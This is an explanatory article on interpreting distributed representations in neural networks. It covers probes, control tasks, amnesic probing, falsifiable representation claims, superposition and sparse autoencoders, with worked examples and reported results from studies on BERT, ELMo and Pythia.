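# Explaining distributed representations in neural networks, and whether the explanations predict behaviour

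## What distributed representations are and why they are hard to put into words

A distributed representation encodes each item as a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many items. Artificial neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots, hold much of what they have learned in this form. A trained network contains long lists of numbers produced by an automatic training process, without labels like the "colour" field that a programmer can look up in a database. Researchers who want to know why a network gave some answer have to work out what the numbers encode, put it into words, and check whether that description is right. The best test is whether the explanation correctly predicts cases that weren't used to build it.

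### The parts of a network

A network consists of simple, connected units. Each unit outputs a number, its activation. To get that number, the unit multiplies the activation of every unit that feeds into it by the strength of the connection (the weight), adds the products, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. One common function replaces negative sums with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples.

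Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer, listed in order, form a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Hidden units are those between the input and the output. Smolensky (1988) pointed out in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* that the training examples give no target values for hidden units, so the learning procedure determines what they compute. Nobody therefore knows in advance what they stand for.

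Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads carry information from other tokens' vectors into the current token's vector. MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks work on each token's vector separately. People usually call the hidden units inside an MLP block the transformer's neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, applies the nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to its activation.

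### Local and distributed codes

The simplest way to represent a set of things is to give each thing its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called this a local representation and said it is easy to understand because the layout of the hardware mirrors the layout of the knowledge. They also warned that designers who set every connection by hand may wrongly feel sure they know how the network behaves, when its behaviour depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences.

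Their case for distributed codes rests on efficiency, and the arithmetic is short. Suppose a layer of on/off units has to record the position of a dot in a space of *k* dimensions. With small zones that do not overlap, one unit per zone, accuracy grows only as the *k*th root of the number of units. Now let the zones be large and overlapping, with radius *r*, and let each unit switch on when the dot is anywhere in its zone. As the dot moves along a line, the code changes every time the dot crosses the edge of a zone. The number of edges it crosses is proportional to the number of zones *n* and to the cross-section of a zone, so the accuracy *a* follows

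*a* ∝ *n r*^(*k*−1).

For a feature with six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate. Each unit has become vaguer and the combination has become sharper, which is bad news for anyone who hopes to read the code one unit at a time: a single active unit reveals only that the dot is somewhere in a large region. The gain disappears when many dots are present at once, because each zone then contains several and the pattern no longer tells them apart. (Superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions, depends on a similar sparseness.)

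Hinton and colleagues also described how damage affects a small network that uses such a code. The network had 30 units for spelling, 20 in the middle and 30 for meaning. It learned to produce the right meaning pattern, which had been chosen at random, for each of 20 three-letter words 99.9% of the time. Removing one middle unit slightly raised the error rate for several words, whereas in a local code it would have deleted one word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times, and in 83 of those failures it produced exactly the meaning of another word.

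The researchers also added noise to the connections of the middle units, which cut performance from 99.3% to 64.3%, and then retrained the network with a few words left out. Performance on the left-out words improved substantially too, even though their meanings were unrelated to those of the retrained words. All the weights help to encode all the words, so retraining on some words removes noise that was also hurting performance on the rest. Someone who believed that each word had its own unit would have wrongly predicted no recovery for the left-out words.

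### The same information with no unit for it

A toy example with two units shows the difficulty. The items are a red square, a blue square, a red circle and a blue circle. Unit 1 outputs 1 for red and −1 for blue, and unit 2 outputs 1 for square and −1 for circle. This code is easy to read because unit 1 represents colour and unit 2 represents shape. The next step is to rotate all four points by 45 degrees about the origin.

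| Item | Before (unit 1, unit 2) | After (unit 1, unit 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 1) | (0, √2) |
| Red circle | (1, −1) | (√2, 0) |
| Blue square | (−1, 1) | (−√2, 0) |
| Blue circle | (−1, −1) | (0, −√2) |

After the rotation, red circle and blue square sit at opposite ends of unit 1, and the other two items give it zero. Looking at unit 1 alone, a researcher would have to describe it as "red circles, or the opposite of blue squares", which English has no word for. But the rotation has lost no information. Adding the two activations and dividing by √2 gives 1 for both red items and −1 for both blue ones. Subtracting unit 1 from unit 2 and dividing by √2 gives 1 for squares and −1 for circles. Colour is now represented by a direction, meaning a fixed weighted combination of units, rather than by a single unit. A later layer that takes weighted sums can change its weights to match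 and compute exactly what it did before. A probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a variable from activations, would also do as well as before.

The rotation is harmless only as long as the next step is a weighted sum. If each unit first replaced negative values with zero, unit 1 would give √2 for a red circle and zero for everything else, and blue squares and blue circles would become indistinguishable. Each MLP neuron applies such a function to its own value, so there is some reason to hope that single neurons correspond to something meaningful. There is less reason to hope this for the separate coordinates of the residual stream, which have no such step.

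In either version, the readout fails on some questions. Suppose an output unit should respond only to red squares and blue circles. For any choice of weights, the weighted sums for those two items add up to zero, and so do the sums for red circles and blue squares. No threshold can therefore lie below both of the first two sums and above both of the other two. Hinton and colleagues gave this argument for dots in a plane, as one aspect of what they called the binding problem. The code records which properties are present but not which ones belong together. The remedy is to use units that respond to combinations of properties, but these units are harder to describe.

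Much confusion about such cases comes from using the word "feature" both for a pattern inside the network and for the thing in the world that the pattern stands for. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend the philosophers' terms "vehicle", for the internal state that carries information, and "content", for what that information is about. Rotating the axes changes the vehicles but not the contents. Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one true decomposition, and would judge any proposed decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. The toy example partly supports this view, since both sets of axes describe the four states perfectly. But the choice between them is hardly arbitrary if later layers use colour for one purpose and shape for another, because the description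 in terms of colour and shape is then shorter and makes it easier to work out what happens next.

### The dispute over symbols

In the 1980s the same difficulty was central to a debate about what an explanation of a thinking system should contain. Connectionists modelled thinking with networks. Their opponents defended what they called the Classical view, that thinking operates on symbols much as a computer program does.

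In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn compared two machines that infer A from "A and B". The first, a Classical machine, writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. This rule works because the expression "A and B" contains the expression "A". The second machine is a network in which exciting a node labelled "A and B" excites another node labelled "A". The first node has no parts that correspond to the parts of its label, and changing the labels would not affect how the network runs. This is true whether the Classical or the connectionist view of the mind is right, and it also applies to the descriptions people write for neurons in a language model.

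They argued that spreading the node over many units does not help, because a pattern can have physical parts that mean nothing by themselves. Suppose the parts do mean something, and a network stores the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally as a set of active features: John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient. The belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary produces the same set, which is the binding problem again. A separate feature for every combination would remove the ambiguity but would require roughly as many features as there are sentences.

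Their main evidence that thought needs real parts was systematicity, by which they meant that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". A person who had memorised a phrase book could easily know one sentence and not the other. If people build both thoughts from the same parts by the same rules, that would explain why the two abilities go together, which would be a coincidence if each thought were a node with no parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement a symbol system, as transistors implement a program, but denied that psychology should look for its explanations at the network level.

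Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had tried many times to build structured representations, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. Hinton and colleagues had sketched a scheme in 1986 that merges the pattern for each part with the pattern for its role and adds up the results. Smolensky (1990) wanted to bring the sources of symbolic power into networks, and his tensor products make the merging exact. He multiplies every number in the pattern for John by every number in the pattern for "agent", which gives a grid of numbers. He does the same for Mary and "patient", then adds the two grids. If the role patterns are perpendicular, a weighted sum of the grid's numbers, with weights set by the "agent" pattern, recovers the pattern for John perfectly. The same rule produces both John-agent and John-patient,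 so the two are no longer unrelated primitives.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that "John" is not present in the summed grid as a separate part that could cause anything. Their rejoinder, subtitled "Why Smolensky's Solution Doesn't Work", appears in *Connectionism and the Philosophy of Mind*, a collection edited by Horgan and Tienson. With the tensor product, researchers can at least test a particular trained network by looking for role-and-filler structure in its activations.

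Smolensky held that a complete, formal and precise account of a network with distributed representations generally exists only at the level of units. His example was a network that turned English verbs into their past tense and represented "go" as a large pattern over features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". An account of such a network in everyday concepts would be incomplete, informal or approximate, and he compared its relation to the unit-level account with that of classical to quantum mechanics. A Classical theorist, by contrast, would expect a good explanation to read like a program, with symbols and rules that apply to any new sentence of the right form. Hinton and colleagues, more conciliatory than Smolensky, regarded distributed codes as one way of implementing symbolic schemes, but suspected that the schemes capture only the coarse features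 of what the network does.

How to treat an explanation's mistakes depends on which of these views fits the network. On the Classical view, a wrong prediction suggests that someone has misidentified the symbols or the rules. On Smolensky's view, some error is normal when a network is described in words, so the task is to find out how large the error is and on which inputs it occurs. Working at the level of individual units would avoid this error, and with a modern network that is as easy as running it. But each run gives the answer for only one input and no basis for predicting the next.

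### Two things an explanation can predict

An explanation of a network's internal state may predict what happens when someone changes that state directly. It may also predict what the network will output on an untried input.

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, give a clear example of predicting the effect of an intervention. They took LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy, and recorded each neuron's activations on 1,024 labelled images. From these they calculated how strongly each neuron counts for or against statements such as "the image shows a 3". One neuron can count for several statements, so the method does not need a neuron to have a single meaning. For images of a given digit, they then chose the 20 neurons in a hidden layer that counted most strongly against it, and replaced each activation *a* with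 *m* − 3*a*, where *m* is the neuron's average. For every digit except 1, the network switched to a different answer every time. In a second test, they tried to make the network answer with a chosen digit when shown images of other digits, by altering the 20 neurons that counted most strongly for the chosen digit. This worked about 60% of the time, except for 3, 4 and 9. The second result is more informative because only one answer counted as a success, whereas any of nine wrong answers did in the first test.

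All of this concerns ordinary images of digits, and it doesn't predict what LeNet would output if given a letter of the alphabet.

The same gap appears in the toy example. Someone who knows the colour direction can predict that moving the state for a red circle two steps along it, towards blue, turns (√2, 0) into (0, −√2), which is the state for a blue circle. But they can't predict the network's answer to an orange circle from the colour direction alone, because they also need to know which point the new input lands on. Knowing which patterns lie close together helps, because similar patterns tend to have similar effects. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If its pattern for gorillas resembles its pattern for chimpanzees, one can predict, without changing anything inside the network, that it will now be more likely to answer that gorillas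 like onions too.

Correctly predicting the network's answers to new inputs also doesn't show that anyone understands how it works inside. Someone who had only watched it sort a few hundred coloured shapes might correctly guess its answer for the orange circle without knowing where it represents colour.

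## Stating a claim about a representation so that it can be shown wrong

The claim that a language model represents whether a sentence's subject is plural could mean several things. The weakest version is that the information is present, so someone could work out the answer from the activations alone. A stronger version is that the network uses the information and would give different outputs without it. An even stronger version specifies what the information is used for, for example that a later layer uses it to choose between "wave" and "waves". Evidence for one of these versions isn't enough to establish a stronger one.

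Researchers working on lie detection have treated these claims as one. Williams and colleagues describe early studies whose probes could detect from a language model's activations whether a statement in its input was true. One research team presented this as extracting the model's beliefs. Two philosophers, Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, replied that the probes generalised poorly, and that an internal state shouldn't count as a belief unless it drives behaviour in a way that fits its content. Marks and Tegmark then built new datasets to address the poor generalisation, and changed the activations to see whether the outputs changed accordingly.

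### Criteria for "represents"

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, took three criteria that many philosophers of cognitive science accept and turned each into an experiment:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property. The test is whether a probe can read the property from activations on which nobody trained it.
- Use: the network uses that information to perform its task. The test is to reduce the information, leave everything else as it was, and see whether the output gets worse in the expected way.
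- Misrepresentation: the activations can be wrong about an input. The test is to take an input on which the network fails, correct the information, and see whether the output improves.

The phrase "in the expected way" matters because an intervention can make a model's answer worse without changing the information it was meant to target. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. If an intervention on number information moves both to 50%, that supports the claim that the model uses this information. If the model switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", its answer may well be worse, but it still has the number right, and the intervention has changed tense instead.

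Leaving everything else unchanged is harder, because the same activations carry many properties and nobody can list them all. Harding suggests training probes for other properties that might matter, such as the sentence's grammatical structure, and checking that their readings hardly change.

An experiment on subject number in *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) comes close to meeting all three criteria. It used an LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time and updates a running state. Probes could predict from the network's internal states whether the subject was singular or plural, so the information was present. Where the network chose the wrong verb form, the probes showed when and where the number information had become corrupted. The researchers then used what the probes had learned to adjust the states during difficult sentences, and the network's accuracy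 rose by a large amount. We would expect this if the network used the information and had sometimes got it wrong. Some doubt remains because, as Harding notes, nothing in this kind of adjustment prevents it from changing other properties too.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to the task criterion, arguing that tying representation to a particular task makes the resulting explanations less general. It also rejects the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. That may be right as a point about definitions, but both criteria are worth keeping when stating a claim that can fail. The task determines which outputs to look at, and a claim that predicts the network's mistakes as well as its successes is easier to refute.

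The use criterion is more important to keep, because information can be present without being used. In an example from *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), tree rings carry information about a tree's age even if no process in the tree treats them as being about age.

### What a probe's score establishes

To train a probe for plural subjects, a researcher runs the network on a few thousand labelled sentences and records the activation vector **h** at one layer and one position in each. On most of these vectors they fit a classifier. A linear probe computes

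*p*(plural) = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and fitting adjusts the weights **w** and the constant *b* until the probabilities match the labels as well as possible. The researcher then scores the probe on the sentences they held back, and compares the result with always guessing the commoner label. An even simpler method, mass-mean probing, skips most of the fitting: its direction is the average vector for plural sentences minus the average vector for singular ones.

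A good score does show that the information is present. Let *H*(*Z*) be the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the activations, and let *L* be the probe's expected loss on new sentences, measured as cross-entropy in bits. The mutual information between label and activations then satisfies

*I*(*Z*; **h**) ≥ *H*(*Z*) − *L*.

With equal numbers of singular and plural sentences, *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit, so a loss of 0.2 bits means that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about grammatical number. A high loss is much weaker evidence that the activations lack this information, since a different classifier might have achieved a lower loss.

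The input sentence already contains all the information the probe is trained to extract. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that if the activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Such a probe could work out the grammar by itself, so its accuracy would be little evidence of what the network had computed.

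Hewitt and Liang used control tasks to measure how much a probe could achieve by memorising words. They trained probes to read parts of speech (45 tags for nouns, verbs and so on) from ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave each word a random tag that it kept wherever it appeared, so "ran" might always count as an adjective. ELMo can't have learned these tags from text, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag to get them right. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

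| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large one could memorise most of an arbitrary list, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer reliably helped, but dropout, the most popular way of limiting probes at the time, did not.

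Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because that layer makes individual words easier to identify.

Control tasks also have problems. In real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this makes the control unlike language, and that a lookup table with no learned parameters would solve it optimally. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task fell substantially when its probes were applied to a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one, so the control score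 depends on the activations as well as the probe. Selectivity therefore seems safer for comparing probes on the same activations than for comparing networks. Researchers still use it. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), for example, builds a control task in the same way.

### Information that the network doesn't need

Even a selective probe may detect a property that makes no difference to the network. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training networks to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. From a standard collection of 392,702 training pairs, they kept only the 102,452 in which both sentences had a singular subject, so distinguishing singular from plural subjects would not help a network learn the task.

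The researchers then probed the network for subject number on both kinds of sentence, keeping the relevant words in the test set out of the probe's training set. For one LSTM design, the probe was right 78.9% of the time, compared with 81.5% when the same design was trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Guessing would give 50%. Results for tense and object number were similar.

Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which other researchers had already trained on large amounts of text. With random initial vectors, the two scores fell to 68.8% and 69.1%, which were still well above chance and about equal.

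The grammatical rules that Ravichander and colleagues used to pick out singular subjects agreed with an existing set of labels only about 88% of the time, so some plural subjects probably remained in the filtered data. Their artificial task avoids this problem. They trained a network to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*, and inserted a *c* at a random later position in half the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the task, yet a probe could detect it in the activations at well above chance. Networks with fewer hidden units retained less information about it, which suggests that a network with spare capacity keeps information that the task doesn't require.

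### Removing the information

A more direct test of whether a model uses information is to delete it and see how the model's behaviour changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this procedure, called iterative nullspace projection (INLP), until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer.

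A drop in performance alone would prove little, since deleting any directions might reduce it. One control was to delete the same number of random directions. Another was to supply the correct labels again, retrain the output layer, and check whether performance recovered.

With every word visible in the input, BERT predicted the right word 94.1% of the time. Deleting the directions for coarse part of speech (12 categories) cut this to 61.9%, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%. A probe could detect the beginnings of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, but deleting the directions for them raised word-prediction accuracy slightly, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across all six properties that Elazar and colleagues studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of deletion, although six properties are too few to be conclusive.

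The result for phrase beginnings also depends on the inputs. When the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its original training, deleting the phrase-beginning information lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while deleting random directions lowered it to 57.5%. The effect is small, but a flat statement that BERT "doesn't use phrase boundaries" would omit it.

The size of the larger effects depended heavily on the deletion method. To delete dependency labels, which describe how each word relates grammatically to another, INLP had removed 738 directions from vectors with only 768 dimensions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran three of the tests with two gentler methods. Mean projection deletes one direction per category, computed from the category averages. LEACE provably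 removes everything a linear probe could use while changing the vectors less. Each cell below gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy after deleting the property, then after deleting the same number of random directions. Accuracy without any deletion was 94.12%.

| Method | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.74 / 4.67 | 14.60 / 4.86 | 72.95 / 90.21 |
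| Mean projection | 79.49 / 93.98 | 65.39 / 93.85 | 86.87 / 94.05 |
| LEACE | 86.82 / 93.71 | 70.96 / 94.01 | 90.18 / 93.95 |

In the rerun of INLP, random deletion did more harm than targeted deletion for two of the three properties, so the experiment could not show that the loss of grammar caused the collapse. The gentler methods support the claim that BERT uses all three properties, but much less heavily than a fall from 94% to 9% would suggest. Harding had already given reasons to expect this kind of problem. INLP makes the probe as uncertain as possible, although the test needs only some increase in uncertainty, and it can disturb any other property whose directions overlap with the deleted ones.

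Deletion and probing can also point to different layers. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced the method of that name, repeated the part-of-speech test on each layer of BERT. Deleting the information made little difference until layer 8 and had its largest effect in layer 11, whereas linear probes read part of speech best in earlier layers. Choosing a layer by probe accuracy would therefore have missed the layers where BERT relied on the information most.

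### From use to mechanism

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, place the step from presence to use within a longer series. They draw on neuroscience, where researchers had to learn many of the same distinctions. Their advice comes down to six points, which they number from zero because the first applies to all the others:

0. Every result depends on how someone measured it, so the choice of measurement is part of the evidence.
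1. The unit of explanation (a neuron, a direction, a group of components) is a hypothesis, to be checked against larger and smaller units.
2. Information that someone can decode may not be information that the network uses.
3. Showing that a component affects the output doesn't show what the component does.
4. Knowing what each component does leaves open how the components depend on one another.
5. Researchers should look for what stays the same across training runs and conditions, and then reconsider the unit with which they began.

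They cite experiments on zebra finches for the step from effect to role (point 3). Temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts a bird's song at once, yet birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. The sudden silencing also upset circuits further along. In language models, the error can go the other way. When researchers disable some of a model's attention heads, later components partly make up for the loss, so the measured effect is too small.

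Hu and colleagues propose stating what operation the component performs and deriving predictions that a rival account wouldn't make. For example, deleting a direction might make BERT worse at choosing between the verb forms "wave" and "waves". The direction might carry the number of the subject, but "wave" is also the form that follows "will", so it might instead carry whether the verb must be in its bare form. Deleting it would hurt performance on either account. The verb "to be" can distinguish the two accounts because its plural form is "are" and its bare form is "be". If pushing along the direction turns "is" into "are", that favours the subject account, while turning "is" into "be" favours the bare-form account.

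Testing how components depend on one another (point 4) can require combining several interventions. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, activity in a motor area on each side of its brain predicts what it will do. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the right pattern, but when they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the waiting period ended. Either side can evidently maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which experimenters couldn't have established by silencing only one side.

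Hu and colleagues support their principles with argument and examples, but they don't test whether studies that follow the principles reach conclusions that hold up better. The principles also don't specify how large an effect has to be, so a researcher can respect every distinction they draw and still make a claim too vague to be shown wrong.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, show how to make a hypothesis testable by improving it in stages. They begin with "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" (DNN means deep neural network), which no experiment could contradict because it's unclear what "foundation" rules out. The prediction that such neurons exist can be tested, but finding them wouldn't show that they matter. A better version predicts that deleting them will lower the network's accuracy.

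The strongest version of a claim about a representation predicts the effect of an intervention and is tested against a rival claim. For example, if a network relies on individual neurons that respond to curves, deleting one should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the neuron is. If the network relies more on curve information spread over many neurons, deleting a direction that combines them should do more damage than deleting single neurons, so either result of that comparison counts against one of the claims.

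They also wanted a baseline for every method, and gave saliency maps as a cautionary example. These are heatmaps meant to show which parts of an image led to a network's decision. Several kinds looked nearly the same after researchers replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, and many resembled the output of a simple edge detector. The maps had looked convincing because people also find edges important.

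*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) uses mass-mean probes on 25 models to look for a direction that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. If the direction encodes grammaticality, it should generalise from one grammatical phenomenon to another, but not to sentence properties that merely correlate with being grammatical. If the second prediction holds, it rules out the rival explanation that the probe detects one of those correlated properties.

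### A template, filled in for plural subjects

A claim about a representation can be clearly shown wrong if it specifies the variable, the location, the form of the code, the range of inputs, a rival hypothesis, and the result that would refute it. For example, a researcher might claim that a direction in BERT encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, with the rival hypothesis that it encodes the number of the noun nearest the verb. The two hypotheses differ on sentences such as "The man with the children ___ at us", where the subject is singular and the nearest noun is plural. The researcher computes the direction only from sentences in which the subject and the nearest noun have the same number, so that both hypotheses fit those sentences equally well.

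| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Variable | Whether the subject of the main clause is plural |
| Location | BERT's layer 8, at the position of the missing verb |
| Form of the code | One direction: the average vector for plural subjects minus the average for singular ones |
| Range of inputs | English sentences in the present tense, with one other noun between subject and verb |
| Rival hypothesis | The direction carries the number of the noun nearest the verb |
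| Refutes presence in this form | On new sentences whose two nouns differ in number, the direction gives the subject's number less than 90% of the time |
| Refutes use | Deleting the direction brings "wave" and "waves" no closer to equal probability than deleting a direction for tense does |
| Refutes the role of setting the verb's number | Pushing a singular sentence towards plural fails to turn "is" into "are", or turns it into "be" |

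For "The man with the children", the main hypothesis predicts a singular reading and the rival a plural one. A score near 50% on such sentences would count against both, and might mean that the direction mixes information about the two nouns.

The test includes a comparison with tense because deleting a single random direction is too weak a baseline. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that deleting as many as 45 random directions at once lowered BERT's score by less than half a percentage point. The role test can also use an interchange intervention, which copies in the state from a sentence with a plural subject, instead of pushing along the direction.

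The 90% threshold is arbitrary, and another researcher might reasonably choose 80%. But the researcher has to fix it before the test, or almost any score above chance will look like success. If the claim then fails on, say, sentences with unusually long gaps between subject and verb, the researcher can restrict it to short gaps. The researcher then has to test the restricted claim on new sentences, because the restriction was based on failures in the old ones.

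## Choosing the unit to explain: directions, curved structures and learned features

The claim about plural subjects assumed that BERT encodes grammatical number along one direction, and much research on language models starts from the same assumption. This assumption is part of the linear representation hypothesis, which *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) divides into two claims. The first is that a model represents every variable along a one-dimensional line, and the second is that the model's state at any moment is the sum of a small number of these representations. If both claims hold, explaining a state means finding the directions and identifying the few that are active. A researcher can describe a direction accurately and still mispredict what the network does with it if either claim is false.

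### Finding a direction by subtraction

Mass-mean probing finds a direction with little computation by subtracting one group's average activation from another's. Anything that has the same average in both groups cancels out. Suppose two units hold the activation (*t* + *s*, *s*), where *t* is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *s* measures how formal the sentence is. If both groups are equally formal on average, the difference between the averages is (2, 0), which is the change in activation when *t* goes from −1 to 1. If the true statements are one point more formal on average, the difference is (3, 1), and the direction mixes truth with formality.

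Training a probe by logistic regression on the balanced data gives a different direction, (1, −1). Formality shifts the first unit, so that unit alone predicts truth poorly, but the first unit minus the second always equals *t*. StefanHex concludes in a post that the best direction for reading a variable usually isn't the best one for changing it. Here, adding (2, 0) to the activation of a false statement gives the activation of an equally formal true one. Adding (1, −1) also flips the probe's reading, but it lowers *s* by one.

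### More features than dimensions

A layer with 768 units has room for only 768 perpendicular directions, but a language model presumably has to keep track of far more things. Superposition is a way to fit them in. The post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes it from neurons responding to unrelated things, which can happen without superposition. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, the rotated code had only two variables in two dimensions, yet each unit mixed them.

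The smallest interesting case has three features in a plane, for example with directions (1, 0) for chess, (−½, √3/2) for knitting and (−½, −√3/2) for tax law. These unit vectors are 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. It can then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

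| Topics in the text | Readouts (chess, knitting, tax law) | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Chess and knitting | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one topic present, the ReLU removes the interference completely. With two, each is recovered at half strength, and with three the vectors cancel, so the activation is the same as for a text about none of them. The scheme therefore works well only if the topics rarely coincide. Among texts that contain at least one of the three topics, about 1% contain more than one if each topic occurs independently in 1% of all texts, compared with 57% if each occurs independently in half of them.

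In a real network, the directions can be much closer to perpendicular. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.03 in magnitude, though the interference adds up when dozens of features are active.

This picture comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which trained tiny networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. Depending on how sparse the features were, a network gave a feature its own dimension, stored it in superposition or dropped it, and the switch between these outcomes was abrupt. The superposed features settled into regular shapes, including triangles like the one above, opposite pairs and pentagons. The paper showed that ordinary training can produce superposition, but it didn't provide a way to find the directions in a large model, where nobody has the list of features.

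### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to learn that list from the activations alone, without labels. Each entry in its dictionary, usually called a latent, has one vector for detecting it and another for writing it back. For an activation **x**, the encoder computes how active each latent is, and the decoder adds up the active latents' vectors:

**f** = ReLU(**E** **x** + **b**)

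**y** = **D** **f** + **c**

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the general form of the loss that training minimises:

loss = ‖**x** − **y**‖² + *λ* *S*(**f**) + *α* *L*(aux)

The first term penalises the squared difference between the original activation and its reconstruction. Without it, the encoder could produce sparse latents unrelated to the activation. The second term penalises using many latents at once. In the simplest version, *S* is the sum of their activations, and *λ* controls the trade-off between accuracy and sparseness. A common alternative, TopK, keeps the *k* most active latents and sets the rest to zero. The optional third term can bring latents that never activate back into use.

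Suppose an SAE has learned the three directions above, uses them for both **E** and **D**, and sets **b** and **c** to zero. A text about chess produces the activation (1, 0.2). The encoder's dot products are 1, −0.33 and −0.67, which the ReLU turns into (1, 0, 0), so the decoder returns (1, 0). The squared error is 0.04, and with *λ* = 0.1 the sparsity penalty is 0.1, for a loss of 0.14. Lowering the chess latent to 0.95 would reduce the loss to 0.1375, so training would push it down slightly. This kind of penalty therefore makes latent values lower than the actual strengths of the features.

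The reconstruction also loses the 0.2 in the second coordinate. That value could be noise or a fourth feature that the dictionary lacks, and we can't tell which from the SAE's output.

### Whether the latents are the network's own parts

If an SAE finds the parts a network really uses, retraining it from different random weights should give the same parts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order. The researchers paired the latents of one SAE with those of the other to maximise the average cosine similarity (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). They counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder vectors both produced that pairing, each with a similarity of at least 0.7.

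Only 42% of the latents were shared between the two SAEs. For a dictionary of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in the other eight. Some unmatched latents were still easy to describe, so a clear description doesn't guarantee that a latent will appear in another SAE. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 at picking out the texts that activated it, but the closest latent in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10.

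Agreement between runs was higher for SAEs with a plain ReLU and a sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs, and higher for smaller dictionaries than for larger ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2 and compared only their decoder vectors. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most latents reappeared in nearly all of them, a smaller group in almost none, and few fell in between.

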